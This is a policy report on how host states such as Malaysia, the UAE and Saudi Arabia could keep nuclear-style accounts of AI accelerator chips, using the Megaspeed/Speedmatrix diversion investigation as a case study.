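# Helping states that host large data centers keep reliable accounts of AI chips

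## What a state must do to account for AI chips

A compute registry is an official record of which AI chips are in a country, where they are, who owns them and who uses them. The relevant chips are accelerators, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and the United States restricts their export, chiefly to keep them out of China. Companies are building very large data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. These countries are host states, meaning that the data centers are on their territory, whoever owns the chips. The US government worries about diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user or use that the rules forbid. It expects host governments to help stop diversion, which is hard to do without knowing what chips are in their countries.

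Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. The US had put new controls on shipments to Malaysia the month before, and he wanted it to send him a list of the importing companies so that he could enforce them. Customs officers need the names to create records in a public registry and then to watch whether the equipment leaves the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

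Such a list would be a start, but it would show only who bought chips. To stop diversion, a government has to know which chips are in the country now and who is using them. After a purchase, chips may be resold, moved to another building, returned to the vendor or shipped abroad. Singapore faced this problem in March 2025, while investigating servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Minister K. Shanmugam said of their final destination that "we do not know for certain at this point" (Fortune, 2025), and his government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for more information.

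Both governments lacked a running account, meaning an opening stock, a record of every change to it, and periodic counts to check the record. States with nuclear material have had to keep such accounts since the 1970s, and writers on AI governance have borrowed the model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes accountancy reports on advanced chips and inspections for undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the chip registry as the counterpart of nuclear material accountancy.

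### How nuclear accounting divides the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to Mutluer's *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, 178 treaty states had such an agreement in force in December 2021. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

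Paragraph 7 of the agreement requires the state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. This is called the state system of accounting and control, or SSAC. The duty rests on the government, which has to bind companies that run reactors through domestic law because they are not parties to the agreement.

The operator (the company that runs the plant) measures what comes in and goes out. Its accounting records must show at any moment what should be present, and its operating records must describe, step by step, how it prepared and took each physical count. It keeps both sets of records for at least five years.

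The safeguards authority is the national body that runs the SSAC. It sets the rules for the operator, inspects the plant and reports to the IAEA on a fixed schedule. It first submits an initial report listing all nuclear material in the country. It then reports any changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical count. If something suggests a loss above an agreed limit, the state must make a special report without delay.

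To verify the reports, IAEA inspectors then compare them with the plant's records, take their own measurements, and may apply seals and surveillance equipment. Twice a year the agency sends the state a statement of what its books should show. On routine inspections IAEA staff may go only to points agreed in advance, whereas the national authority should be able to enter any plant at any time. The IAEA also has to make full use of the state's own system and avoid duplicating it, so a poor national system is a problem for the agency as well as the state. Yamada writes in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* that the performance of national authorities significantly affects how well and how cheaply safeguards work.

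An operator's own count will find its clerical mistakes, but it takes an authority outside the operator to find one that is hiding something, and a body outside the country to find a government that is doing the same. No international body verifies a host state's own account of its chips. Officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, do visit foreign sites, but to check compliance with American rules.

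### The parts of the system

The IAEA (2021) guidelines for ISSAS list the parts of an SSAC: a legal framework, accounting and reporting, control of imports and exports, an information system, national inspections, and trained and funded staff. ISSAS is a voluntary review in which a visiting team examines a state's arrangements. COMPASS, a newer assistance program, covers the same areas over several years.

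Most of these would apply to chips with little change. The law would name an authority and require a license to import or hold accelerators above some level of computing power. US export rules already measure that power as total processing performance (TPP), so a state could copy a threshold from them. Customs would match each declared import to an entry in the registry, and inspectors would visit sites.

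A state needs to think most carefully about the unit for which its accounts must balance. Nuclear regulators call this unit a material balance area, an area small enough that someone can measure everything entering or leaving it. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes accounting for these areas, for the facility and for the state, with each level built on the one below. For chips, the data center is probably the wrong unit. Many data centers house tenants, companies that rent space and install their own servers, and the landlord may not know what those servers contain. Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which drew on the national news agency. If only the landlord reports, the accounts will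 miss those chips. A balance area for chips should therefore cover what one party has in its custody, such as a tenant's servers, an operator's hall or a distributor's warehouse.

### The balance

Within an area the arithmetic is simple:

opening stock + receipts − shipments and losses = book inventory

The book inventory is what the records show should be present, and the physical inventory is what people find when they count. Nuclear accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF). The U.S. Department of Energy's glossary defines it as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the opening physical inventory, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases and PE is the closing physical inventory.

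Here is an invented example. A data center counts its accelerators, finds 20,000, and counts again six months later.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 20,000 |
| Received | + 4,096 |
| Shipped to another site | − 512 |
| Returned to the vendor | − 230 |
| Scrapped | − 60 |
| Book inventory | 23,294 |
| Closing physical inventory | 23,240 |
| Unexplained | 54 |

The difference of 54 is about 0.23% of the book inventory. In a plant that processes uranium as gas or powder, a gap of that proportion could fall within the error of the scales, and accountants there expect some difference every time. At a site that holds only separate, countable items, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls any difference a serious problem, because either someone has lost, diverted or misplaced an item or the bookkeeping is inadequate. By that standard, the data center must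 search for 54 particular objects. Some may be on a repair shelf, and others may have gone back to the vendor in the last week of the period, before anyone entered the return.

The serial numbers of accelerators are more useful than the total count. Suppose inspectors match serial numbers and find 70 chips in the books that are missing from the racks, and 16 in the racks that are missing from the books. The net shortfall is still 54, but if the 16 are unrecorded replacements that the vendor sent for faulty units, there are 70 missing chips to explain. Similarly, a registry that stores only quantities can show no discrepancy while somebody replaces new chips with old ones. In November, Malaysia was considering a law that would have operators disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import, as Reuters reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips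 use* (2026). Tom's Hardware, a technology site, objected that the minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect, according to The Vanguard USA. Power data might expose a large discrepancy, but Tom's Hardware thought it virtually impossible to work out a chip count from power consumption alone.

Other lines in the table also have weak points. The 512 shipped accelerators should appear as 512 receipts at another site, and if another company runs that site, only someone who can see both companies' records can check. The 4,096 received should match the number the seller dispatched. If the seller invoiced 4,104, then eight chips, the usual content of one server, went missing in transit, and no count inside the building would reveal it. Scrapping is even easier to abuse. Nuclear safeguards end only when the IAEA determines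 that material has been used up, or diluted or lost beyond practical recovery. An accelerator that an operator writes off may still work in someone else's rack, so the 60 scrapped accelerators need proof of destruction.

The opening stock is the most important figure, because its errors carry into every later balance. An operator that leaves 1,000 accelerators out of its first declaration can sell them a year later and the books will still balance. INFCIRC/153 addresses this with an initial report, which IAEA inspectors may check on site before routine inspections begin. Establishing the opening stock is harder for host states that start a registry now, because chips are already in the country. Malaysia had 55 data center projects in operation by November, out of 117 that it had approved. If it only recorded imports from some future date, it would have receipts but no opening stock to add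 them to.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are discrete objects, so the expected gap between the records and a physical count is zero. They are also easier to account for than the other inputs to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a table comparing them with training data, algorithms and skilled people. It describes high-end chips as fairly specialized and typically located in data centers, with a fairly large physical footprint, while training data and algorithms have a small one.

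Uranium is radioactive, so equipment at a border can detect it. Chips emit no such radiation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as a reason why their diversion is harder to detect. To check a shipment of chips, a customs officer has to rely on the paperwork or open the box.

Even opening the box may not confirm that the right chips are there, because serial-number labels can be faked. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are only allegations, but they show what inspectors have to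 plan for. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives in advance, and that inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment works. They add that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

The largest difference from nuclear accounting is that chips can be used remotely. Anyone who wants to make a bomb from nuclear material has to obtain the material, so tracking how much there is and where it is goes a long way toward tracking its use. A chip can stay in a rack in Johor, with its serial number correctly recorded, and do all its work for a customer abroad. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report of a roughly similar case, which Malaysia was looking into in June 2025. Chinese engineers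 had reportedly flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. If the report is accurate, the engineers didn't need to move any chips across a border, and the data centers' chip counts would still have matched their records.

For this reason Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions that nuclear accounting can mostly treat together: whether a chip is where it should be, whether the party that has it or has access to it is legitimate, and whether that party is doing something forbidden with it. The evidence is weaker for each question than for the one before. Chips can be counted at their location, but evidence of who uses them comes from contracts and company records, which a determined buyer can make look innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a register in which data center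 operators note the general type and size of each job, and concludes that an operator could probably falsify it, for instance by splitting one large training run into several that look unrelated. A compute registry can therefore show where chips are and who has contracted to use them, but it should not be presented as a reliable record of what they compute. The information about users will matter soon, because Washington announced in November that it would act against data centers that give Chinese firms remote access to chips those firms are not allowed to buy.

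### What a credible registry has to do

The nuclear duties and the distinctive features of chips give a list of functions for a chip registry. Outsiders would have reason to doubt a registry that did not reliably perform all of them.

1. Define what counts: which chips, above what computing power, and whether the unit is the accelerator or the server.
2. Bind everyone who has custody of such chips, tenants and distributors included, by license and with penalties.
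3. Establish an opening stock on a stated date, and check it against sellers' records and by visits.
4. Record each receipt, transfer, return, export and scrapping by serial number, soon after it happens.
5. Match the registry to customs declarations, both inward and outward.
6. Require physical counts and reconcile them number by number.
7. Inspect without relying on the operator's word, and test that the machines are real.
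8. Record who owns each group of chips, who operates them and which customers can reach them remotely, and mark how good the evidence is for each entry.
9. Chase discrepancies to an explanation, by a deadline, and report the ones that stay open.
10. Let someone outside the government check the result without exposing business secrets.

The last item is the least developed for chips, but the nuclear precedent for it is more reassuring to companies than they might expect. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and, with narrow exceptions, may not share what it learns with any other state.

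### What makes a regulator weak

A regulator is weak if it lacks law, data, staff or access, whatever its country's reputation. Each of these can be tested, and most of the tests come from the ISSAS guidelines. By law, the regulator should be able to issue binding rules and punish those who break them, and it should be separate from the bodies that promote the industry. It should hold records that it can reconcile with a count of the chips. It needs enough competent staff and a budget that keeps pace with the industry. It should also have the right to enter any relevant site at any time and to demand documents within a reasonable period.

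Malaysia fails the data test by its minister's own account. It does have some law, because in 2025 it imposed controls on the movement of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Its separation of duties is more doubtful. The minister asking Washington for the list heads the ministry of investment, trade and industry, and in the same parliamentary session he urged data center companies to go ahead with their projects. Staffing will also be strained if the 62 approved projects that were not yet running in November open as planned. A rich, well-administered state could do worse on these tests if, for example, none of its officials had the right to enter a tenant's server room.

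Views differ on who should perform these functions. One view is that the host state should build its own accounting authority, as states with nuclear material had to, and accept outside help while it learns. Another is that the accounts should stay with the exporting state, in practice the United States, which licenses the chips and can make sellers and buyers report to it. A third is that states should rely on the operators, who already track their servers for commercial reasons, and have outsiders audit their records.

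## What host governments can see today

Whoever keeps the accounts will have to start from the records that host governments hold now. Malaysia's are the easiest to examine, because in November and December 2026 a US investigation of one company pushed Malaysian ministers to explain, week by week, what they knew about the chips in their country. The government controlled chip exports but had almost no record of imports.

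### Malaysia controls only the exit

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI accelerators, but since July 2025 it has required one from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The ministry restated both points on 13 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

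The permit rule comes from Directive 1/2025, which the Strategic Trade Controller, an official in the ministry, issued on 14 July 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. AI chips are not on the act's list of goods that need export permits, so the directive relies on section 12, a catch-all for unlisted goods. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025) explains the steps. An exporter who knows or believes that the chips may serve a "restricted activity" must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before export. The secretariat decides whether the shipment needs a permit, and if it does, the exporter applies for one. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million), and an individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million,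 up to ten years in prison, or both. The maximum penalties are halved for an unknowing breach.

The act defines a restricted activity as supporting weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, or dealing with people who do so. Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded that, on a plain reading, exporters who have no reason to suspect such a link need not notify anyone. Selling accelerators to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a chatbot would not obviously count. The firm left open whether the ministry would demand notice in every case, and the ministry's statement of November 2026 describes a permit requirement with no such limit. Malaysia has also notified the World Trade Organization of "non-automatic licensing" for exports of advanced AI chips, which means officials can refuse a license (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). If a court preferred the narrower reading, the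 permit records would cover only exporters who reported suspicions about their customers.

Even on the broader reading, exit permits cannot produce an account. A permit file gives the ministry only the shipments that exporters chose to declare, which is part of one figure in a book inventory. Smugglers don't apply for permits, but an accountant would normally catch them because the chips they had received would still be in the books and no longer in the racks. If a company imports 8,000 accelerators, installs 5,000 and sends 3,000 to China labeled as ordinary computer parts, the permit file will show no exports and a visiting inspector will find 5,000 accelerators running. Neither observation will reveal the missing 3,000, because nobody in the government has the import figure of 8,000 to compare with the 5,000.

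This arrangement has understandable reasons. Strategic trade laws aim to keep dangerous goods from reaching weapons programs, and goods arriving for a local buyer don't look like a danger. Malaysia's act covers export, transshipment, transit and brokering, but not imports. The government also wants investment that depends on accelerators. Data centers accounted for 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, and requiring import permits would delay those projects. When Washington pressed Malaysia in 2025, it wanted to reduce the flow of chips to China, which an exit rule addresses directly.

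Malaysian customs receives import declarations, and giving false information in them is an offense under the Customs Act 1967. But the declarations serve mainly to assess duty and compile trade statistics, and the trade ministry evidently could not turn them into a list of who held which chips. On 12 November Johari, the trade minister, told reporters that the United States could ask Malaysia at any time, and that his government could check and say where the data centers using the chips were, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Nineteen days later he told parliament that the government did not know who was importing them. Both statements can be true, because the government can find the buildings it has approved without knowing what is inside them.

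### Speedmatrix as an accounting case

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that separated from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated by the news aggregator HeadTopics in *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. US authorities are investigating whether some of it went to China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In Malaysia, Speedmatrix is a tenant and imports its own servers and chips.

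The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* recounts a 2025 New York Times report, based on trade records, that more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology restricted from export to China had gone to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Journalists could therefore partly reconstruct the receipts of a company whose imports the government had never recorded as chips. The reconstruction is rough because a shipment can contain one circuit board or a hundred servers, so nobody can work out an opening stock from the number of shipments.

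All of those shipments arrived before Directive 1/2025 took effect on 14 July 2025. Exporters did not need a permit under the directive to send the chips out of Malaysia before that date, so the ministry's permit records would not show whether any had left by then. Investigators would have to rely on customs declarations.

Records from Sayari, a corporate intelligence platform, show a later shipment of an Nvidia baseboard (the board on which accelerators are mounted), which reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The delivery might have been a resale, a repair or an old order. A registry that recorded the sender and the reason for each receipt would show which.

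#### What the inspections could establish

Officials from several bodies visited Megaspeed's premises, and the dispute over what those visits proved is instructive.

In September 2024 an official from BIS, the US export-control agency, visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia to look into the size of the company's purchases. Three people who knew about the inspections told The New York Times that American officials worried that Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes might be shipped elsewhere after the inspectors left. The officials also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China. This account comes from an Arabic summary of the newspaper's report, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

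In May 2025 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this in a joint statement in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The reported parts of the statement give no chip count or result. Singaporean officers have no authority in Johor, so the check presumably took place in Singapore, in which case it would have revealed little about servers in Malaysian data halls.

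In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, MITI and Nvidia, among others, had carried out several on-site inspections and reviews over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 MITI replied that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centers. The Business Times had asked the ministry which facilities it had visited, what it had found and whether the visits were part of a formal investigation, but had received no answer by publication.

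Quite possibly, nobody was lying about the visits. If an inspector walks through a hall and sees servers running, but has no list of what should be there, he cannot find anything missing. The company can then truthfully say that he found nothing wrong, and the ministry can truthfully say that he cleared nobody. The IAEA avoids this kind of argument because its safeguards agreements require it to tell the state the results of its inspections and its conclusions for each material balance area. Malaysia could do something similar for chips at little cost. After each visit, the ministry would give the company a short record of the date, the site, the serial numbers its staff checked and the list they checked them against, so that the company could claim no more than the record supported.

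Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to inventory all its accelerators and independently verify its compliance. This would be the first physical inventory announced in the case. If the firm checks its count only against Megaspeed's own purchase records, it will detect sloppy bookkeeping but miss any purchases the company left out. To test for diversion, it needs to check the count against the sellers' lists of what they sold to Megaspeed.

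#### Allegation and finding

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send items covered by US export controls to companies on this list, and officials refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. It did not state that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. The post also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

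Bloomberg reported on 9 November a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's shipments and Nvidia's reports to the US authorities, according to a Ukrainian summary, LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). Nuclear accountants would call this a shipper-receiver difference, meaning that two parties recorded different quantities for the same transfers. The gap is a reason to investigate, but some of it could come from chips bought through middlemen, or from one side counting servers while the other counts chips. Nobody has reported a physical count showing that the chips are missing.

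The other report concerns a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. A Chinese company had offered the rack as loan collateral, and the lender's filings gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer, citing company policy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The Chinese company says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to the site, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. If host states recorded serial numbers at import, any of them could check in minutes whether the rack had entered its territory.

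#### Who held which part of the record

Speedmatrix also shows how hard it is to fill in the columns for owner, operator and user. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. If both reports are right, one set of machines had a landlord, a tenant that ran them, a customer that used them and a creditor with a claim on them. A registry with a single "owner" field would record only one of these parties, and the choice could be arbitrary.

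Malaysia's position on investigating shifted within days. On 10 November Johari said Malaysia had not opened an investigation, and on 12 November he said he had no plans for one. He could not see which law to use if Speedmatrix was buying chips for its own use in the data centers. On 13 November the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips had left the country. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Johari still said he had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, although he had told reporters the week before that some tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them. He wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

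Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, and is checking whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia later went somewhere else. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not have full information on where the chips ended up. Singapore had asked the United States for some, he said, and "not all of it was forthcoming". Singapore has the export declarations for the servers, Malaysian customs has the import declarations, and Nvidia and the US Commerce Department have the sales records. None of the three governments can account for the chips alone, and each has mostly been asking the others for documents.

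The hardware may soon move again. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company, told lenders in late November that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, which had leased 18 megawatts of capacity from it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Malaysia's investment authority has also advised all operators not to host the companies on the US list. That may be sensible, but it means a tenant under investigation has to remove its servers before any Malaysian official has announced a count of them. A registry would require an inventory before the move and another at the destination.

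### The law Malaysia is planning

Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, which it expects to put before parliament in 2027 if the cabinet agrees. Johari said on 12 November that data centers would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator) they bring in. Under the US rule of November 2026, data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain an American license. Operators may therefore have to give Washington details of their Chinese customers before any Malaysian law requires them to give such details to the Malaysian government. Johari acknowledged in late November that his ministry did not yet have those details.

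Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This keeps ordinary graphics cards out of the registry and saves Malaysia from writing its own threshold, but the scope of the Malaysian record will change whenever Washington amends its rules. Rahmat Lim & Partners noted that the exit directive applies to advanced chips whatever their country of origin. If the import record covers US-controlled chips and the export record covers all advanced chips, the difference between receipts and shipments won't mean much because they will refer to different sets of goods. Malaysia could fix this by using one list for both.

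It is also unclear whom the duty will bind. Johari described it as applying to data centers and companies that apply to build them, but Speedmatrix was a tenant in halls that others had built. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation operators, which supply space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, may know little about who finally uses the computing power. He thought the first priority should be a secure, confidential channel for reporting to the authorities. In November the ministry used the investment authority's records to say that a company was neither an operator nor a tenant of a Malaysian data center. The authority must therefore have at least a partial list of tenants, which is a useful starting point.

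#### Why electricity is a poor substitute for counting

Electricity use is an imperfect measure of how many chips a data center holds because, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out, chips vary in how much power they draw in practice. It still seems the most objective part of the disclosure, since an operator can hide a box of chips but not a power bill.

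An inspector would estimate the number of accelerators in a hall by dividing the hall's power by the power per accelerator, including that accelerator's share of the server, network and cooling. If a tenant draws a steady 18 megawatts, for example, the hall contains about 12,900 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 9,000 at 2.0 kilowatts each. These figures are invented, but the real power per accelerator depends on the model, the cooling and the workload, and an inspector who doesn't know these will be wrong by thousands. Removing 500 accelerators would reduce demand by a megawatt or less, which a lighter workload could also explain.

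Unplugged chips draw no power, so a meter would have recorded nothing unusual about the boxed equipment that worried the American officials who visited in 2024. Metering is better suited to finding undeclared sites and to catching operators who claim a full hall but run an almost empty one.

Johari also wants to use the electricity data to charge operators for the capacity they reserve, so one that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. This would discourage companies from reserving power they won't need for one to three years. It's a reasonable grid policy, and the ministry will have the figures anyway, but they shouldn't replace a count of the chips.

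#### The case against the list of functions

The table compares the Speedmatrix case and the bill, as ministers have described it, with the ten functions of a credible registry from Section 1. The bill may contain more than ministers have said.

| Function | In the Speedmatrix case | In the law as described |
|---|---|---|
| Define what counts | Chip specifications for exports only | GPUs under US export controls |
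| Bind everyone with custody | No license for importers or tenants | Data centers; tenants unclear |
| Establish an opening stock | None | None announced |
| Record changes by serial number | None | Number of GPUs imported; no mention of serial numbers |
| Match to customs declarations | Started in November 2026, after the allegations | No mention |
| Require physical counts | No official count announced; the company has hired a law firm | No mention |
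| Inspect independently | Visits without a published scope or result | No mention |
| Record owners, operators and remote users | No data on customers in China | Operators and locations; customer data to follow |
| Chase discrepancies | No book figure to compare with a count | No mention |
| Allow an outside check | The US may ask, case by case | No mention |

The law would begin to address the definition, receipts and the identity of operators, but its most important omission is the opening stock. If the law covers only GPUs that companies bring in after it takes effect, the accounts will exclude the chips in the 55 data centers already running and any chips that have left by then. A one-time declaration by every operator and tenant, on a fixed date and with serial numbers, would close most of this gap. The government could ask for it well before parliament votes, at least as a voluntary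 measure.

### The Gulf states

No similar case has shown how the Gulf governments work, so outsiders know more about which bodies have powers than about how those bodies use them.

In the United Arab Emirates, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation licenses trade in dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security oversees customs, while the individual emirates' customs departments handle the cargo. The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority regulates communications, and free zones license the companies inside them. In Saudi Arabia, the Zakat, Tax and Customs Authority clears imports, and the Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates data center and cloud services. It is harder to identify a single Saudi office in charge of re-exports of sensitive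 goods.

Customs bodies like these typically collect a shipment's consignee, value, weight and tariff code. Export licensing bodies collect the declared end user, and communications regulators collect details of providers and their facilities. A registry could draw on all of these records, but none of them is a running count of accelerators. Like Malaysia, both countries would face the problem of combining records that different offices collected for different reasons.

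Host governments do have one advantage, because a few large buyers account for much of the demand. The most prominent in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and in Saudi Arabia it is Humain, an AI company set up by the country's sovereign wealth fund. Establishing an opening stock should be much easier from a few purchase ledgers than from dozens of landlords and an unknown number of tenants. But these buyers are close to the state. G42's chairman, for example, is the UAE's national security adviser. An official who found 300 accelerators missing from such a company would need unusual protection to report it, and outsiders would want to know what that protection was.

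#### How a strike enters the books

In March 2026 drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. A chip registry for the region has to allow for such strikes, because they destroy chips, prevent people from counting them and give owners a reason to move the surviving ones quickly.

Nuclear accounting has a category for accidental loss, which the IAEA's model agreement defines as known quantities of nuclear material that an operational accident has made irretrievable. An attack is not an operational accident, but the requirement that the lost quantity be known is still useful for chip accounting.

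Suppose a hall has 6,000 accelerators on its books. After an attack, the staff can reach and scan 4,900. They find another 600 in burnt racks, with legible serial numbers, and the remaining 500 are in a part of the building that nobody can enter. The registry should list the 4,900 as present, the 600 as damaged until someone witnesses their destruction or the vendor confirms receiving them, and the 500 as unverified, with a date for another attempt to check them. An operator in a hurry, perhaps with an insurance claim to file, would prefer to write off all 1,100 at once, but any that still worked would then be off the books and easy to sell.

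The authority needs a recent copy of the list of serial numbers outside the building, and preferably outside the country, in case the original is lost. It also needs a procedure for emergency moves. Requiring 30 days' advance notice, as Malaysia's directive does, is impractical when a company is evacuating servers from a damaged site. The company could instead move them first and declare every serial number within a few days of arrival.

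Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in November that no mechanism obliged data center operators to tell anyone if a flood damaged their facilities, according to Malaysiakini. He was concerned about interruptions to digital services, and is considering a duty to report incidents. Including the serial numbers of damaged accelerators in those reports would make them useful for the chip accounts as well.

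### Indonesia and Thailand

Megaspeed had stakes in companies in both countries, and the Arabic summary of The New York Times' report mentions chips going to data centers in Indonesia as well as Malaysia. Thailand's Department of Foreign Trade administers a 2019 law on goods related to weapons of mass destruction, and Malaysia adapted a roughly similar law for chips. Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive law on strategic trade, so its customs service and trade ministry would have less to adapt. Neither kind of law would by itself give a government a count of the accelerators that had entered the country.

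The US listing of November 2026 shows that even names and addresses are unreliable. BIS placed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry replied that the investment authority had no record of the company, and Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. BIS also gave "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny. A customs officer in Jakarta who searched the list for Indonesian companies would miss PT Megaspeed International, and an officer in Bangkok who found "7Road International" on an invoice could not tell from the name which company had bought the goods. Registries in the region would need to identify companies by registration number and country of incorporation, and to share those details with one another.

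## First view: the host state should build its own accounting authority

The main argument for having the host state keep the accounts is that it has the legal power to make companies cooperate. Speedmatrix, for example, keeps its servers in data centers that other companies own. Anyone who wants to count them needs either the consent of both Speedmatrix and the data center owner or legal authority, which in Malaysia only the Malaysian government has. American officials can visit Malaysian data centers only with permission. Nvidia can question its customers and stop selling to them, but it cannot force a data center owner to let anyone in. A host government can require a license from everyone who holds accelerators on its territory, make them all report, send inspectors unannounced and prosecute those who lie.

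A host government can also track chips that are missing from everyone else's records. The exporting state knows what it licensed and the seller knows what it sold, but neither will necessarily learn that a tenant in Johor has sold used servers to a company in Penang. Accelerators made in China, or shipped from a third country under a false description, may not appear in any American record. A rule that binds every holder would cover all these chips.

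The government can also compare several records. Suppose a tenant reports 2,000 accelerators, customs declarations attribute 3,000 to it, and its hall draws enough power for roughly 3,000. Neither the power draw nor the customs declarations would prove much alone, but together they justify a visit. Anyone outside the host government would have to ask for these figures before comparing them.

Nuclear safeguards also make the government responsible for the accounts. Malaysia cannot yet keep such accounts for chips, and other hosts may be no better prepared. Supporters of the first view can reply that many nuclear authorities have been weak too, and that the IAEA has a method for strengthening them. It finds the gaps with an ISSAS review, then helps fill them through COMPASS.

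### How the IAEA reviews a national system

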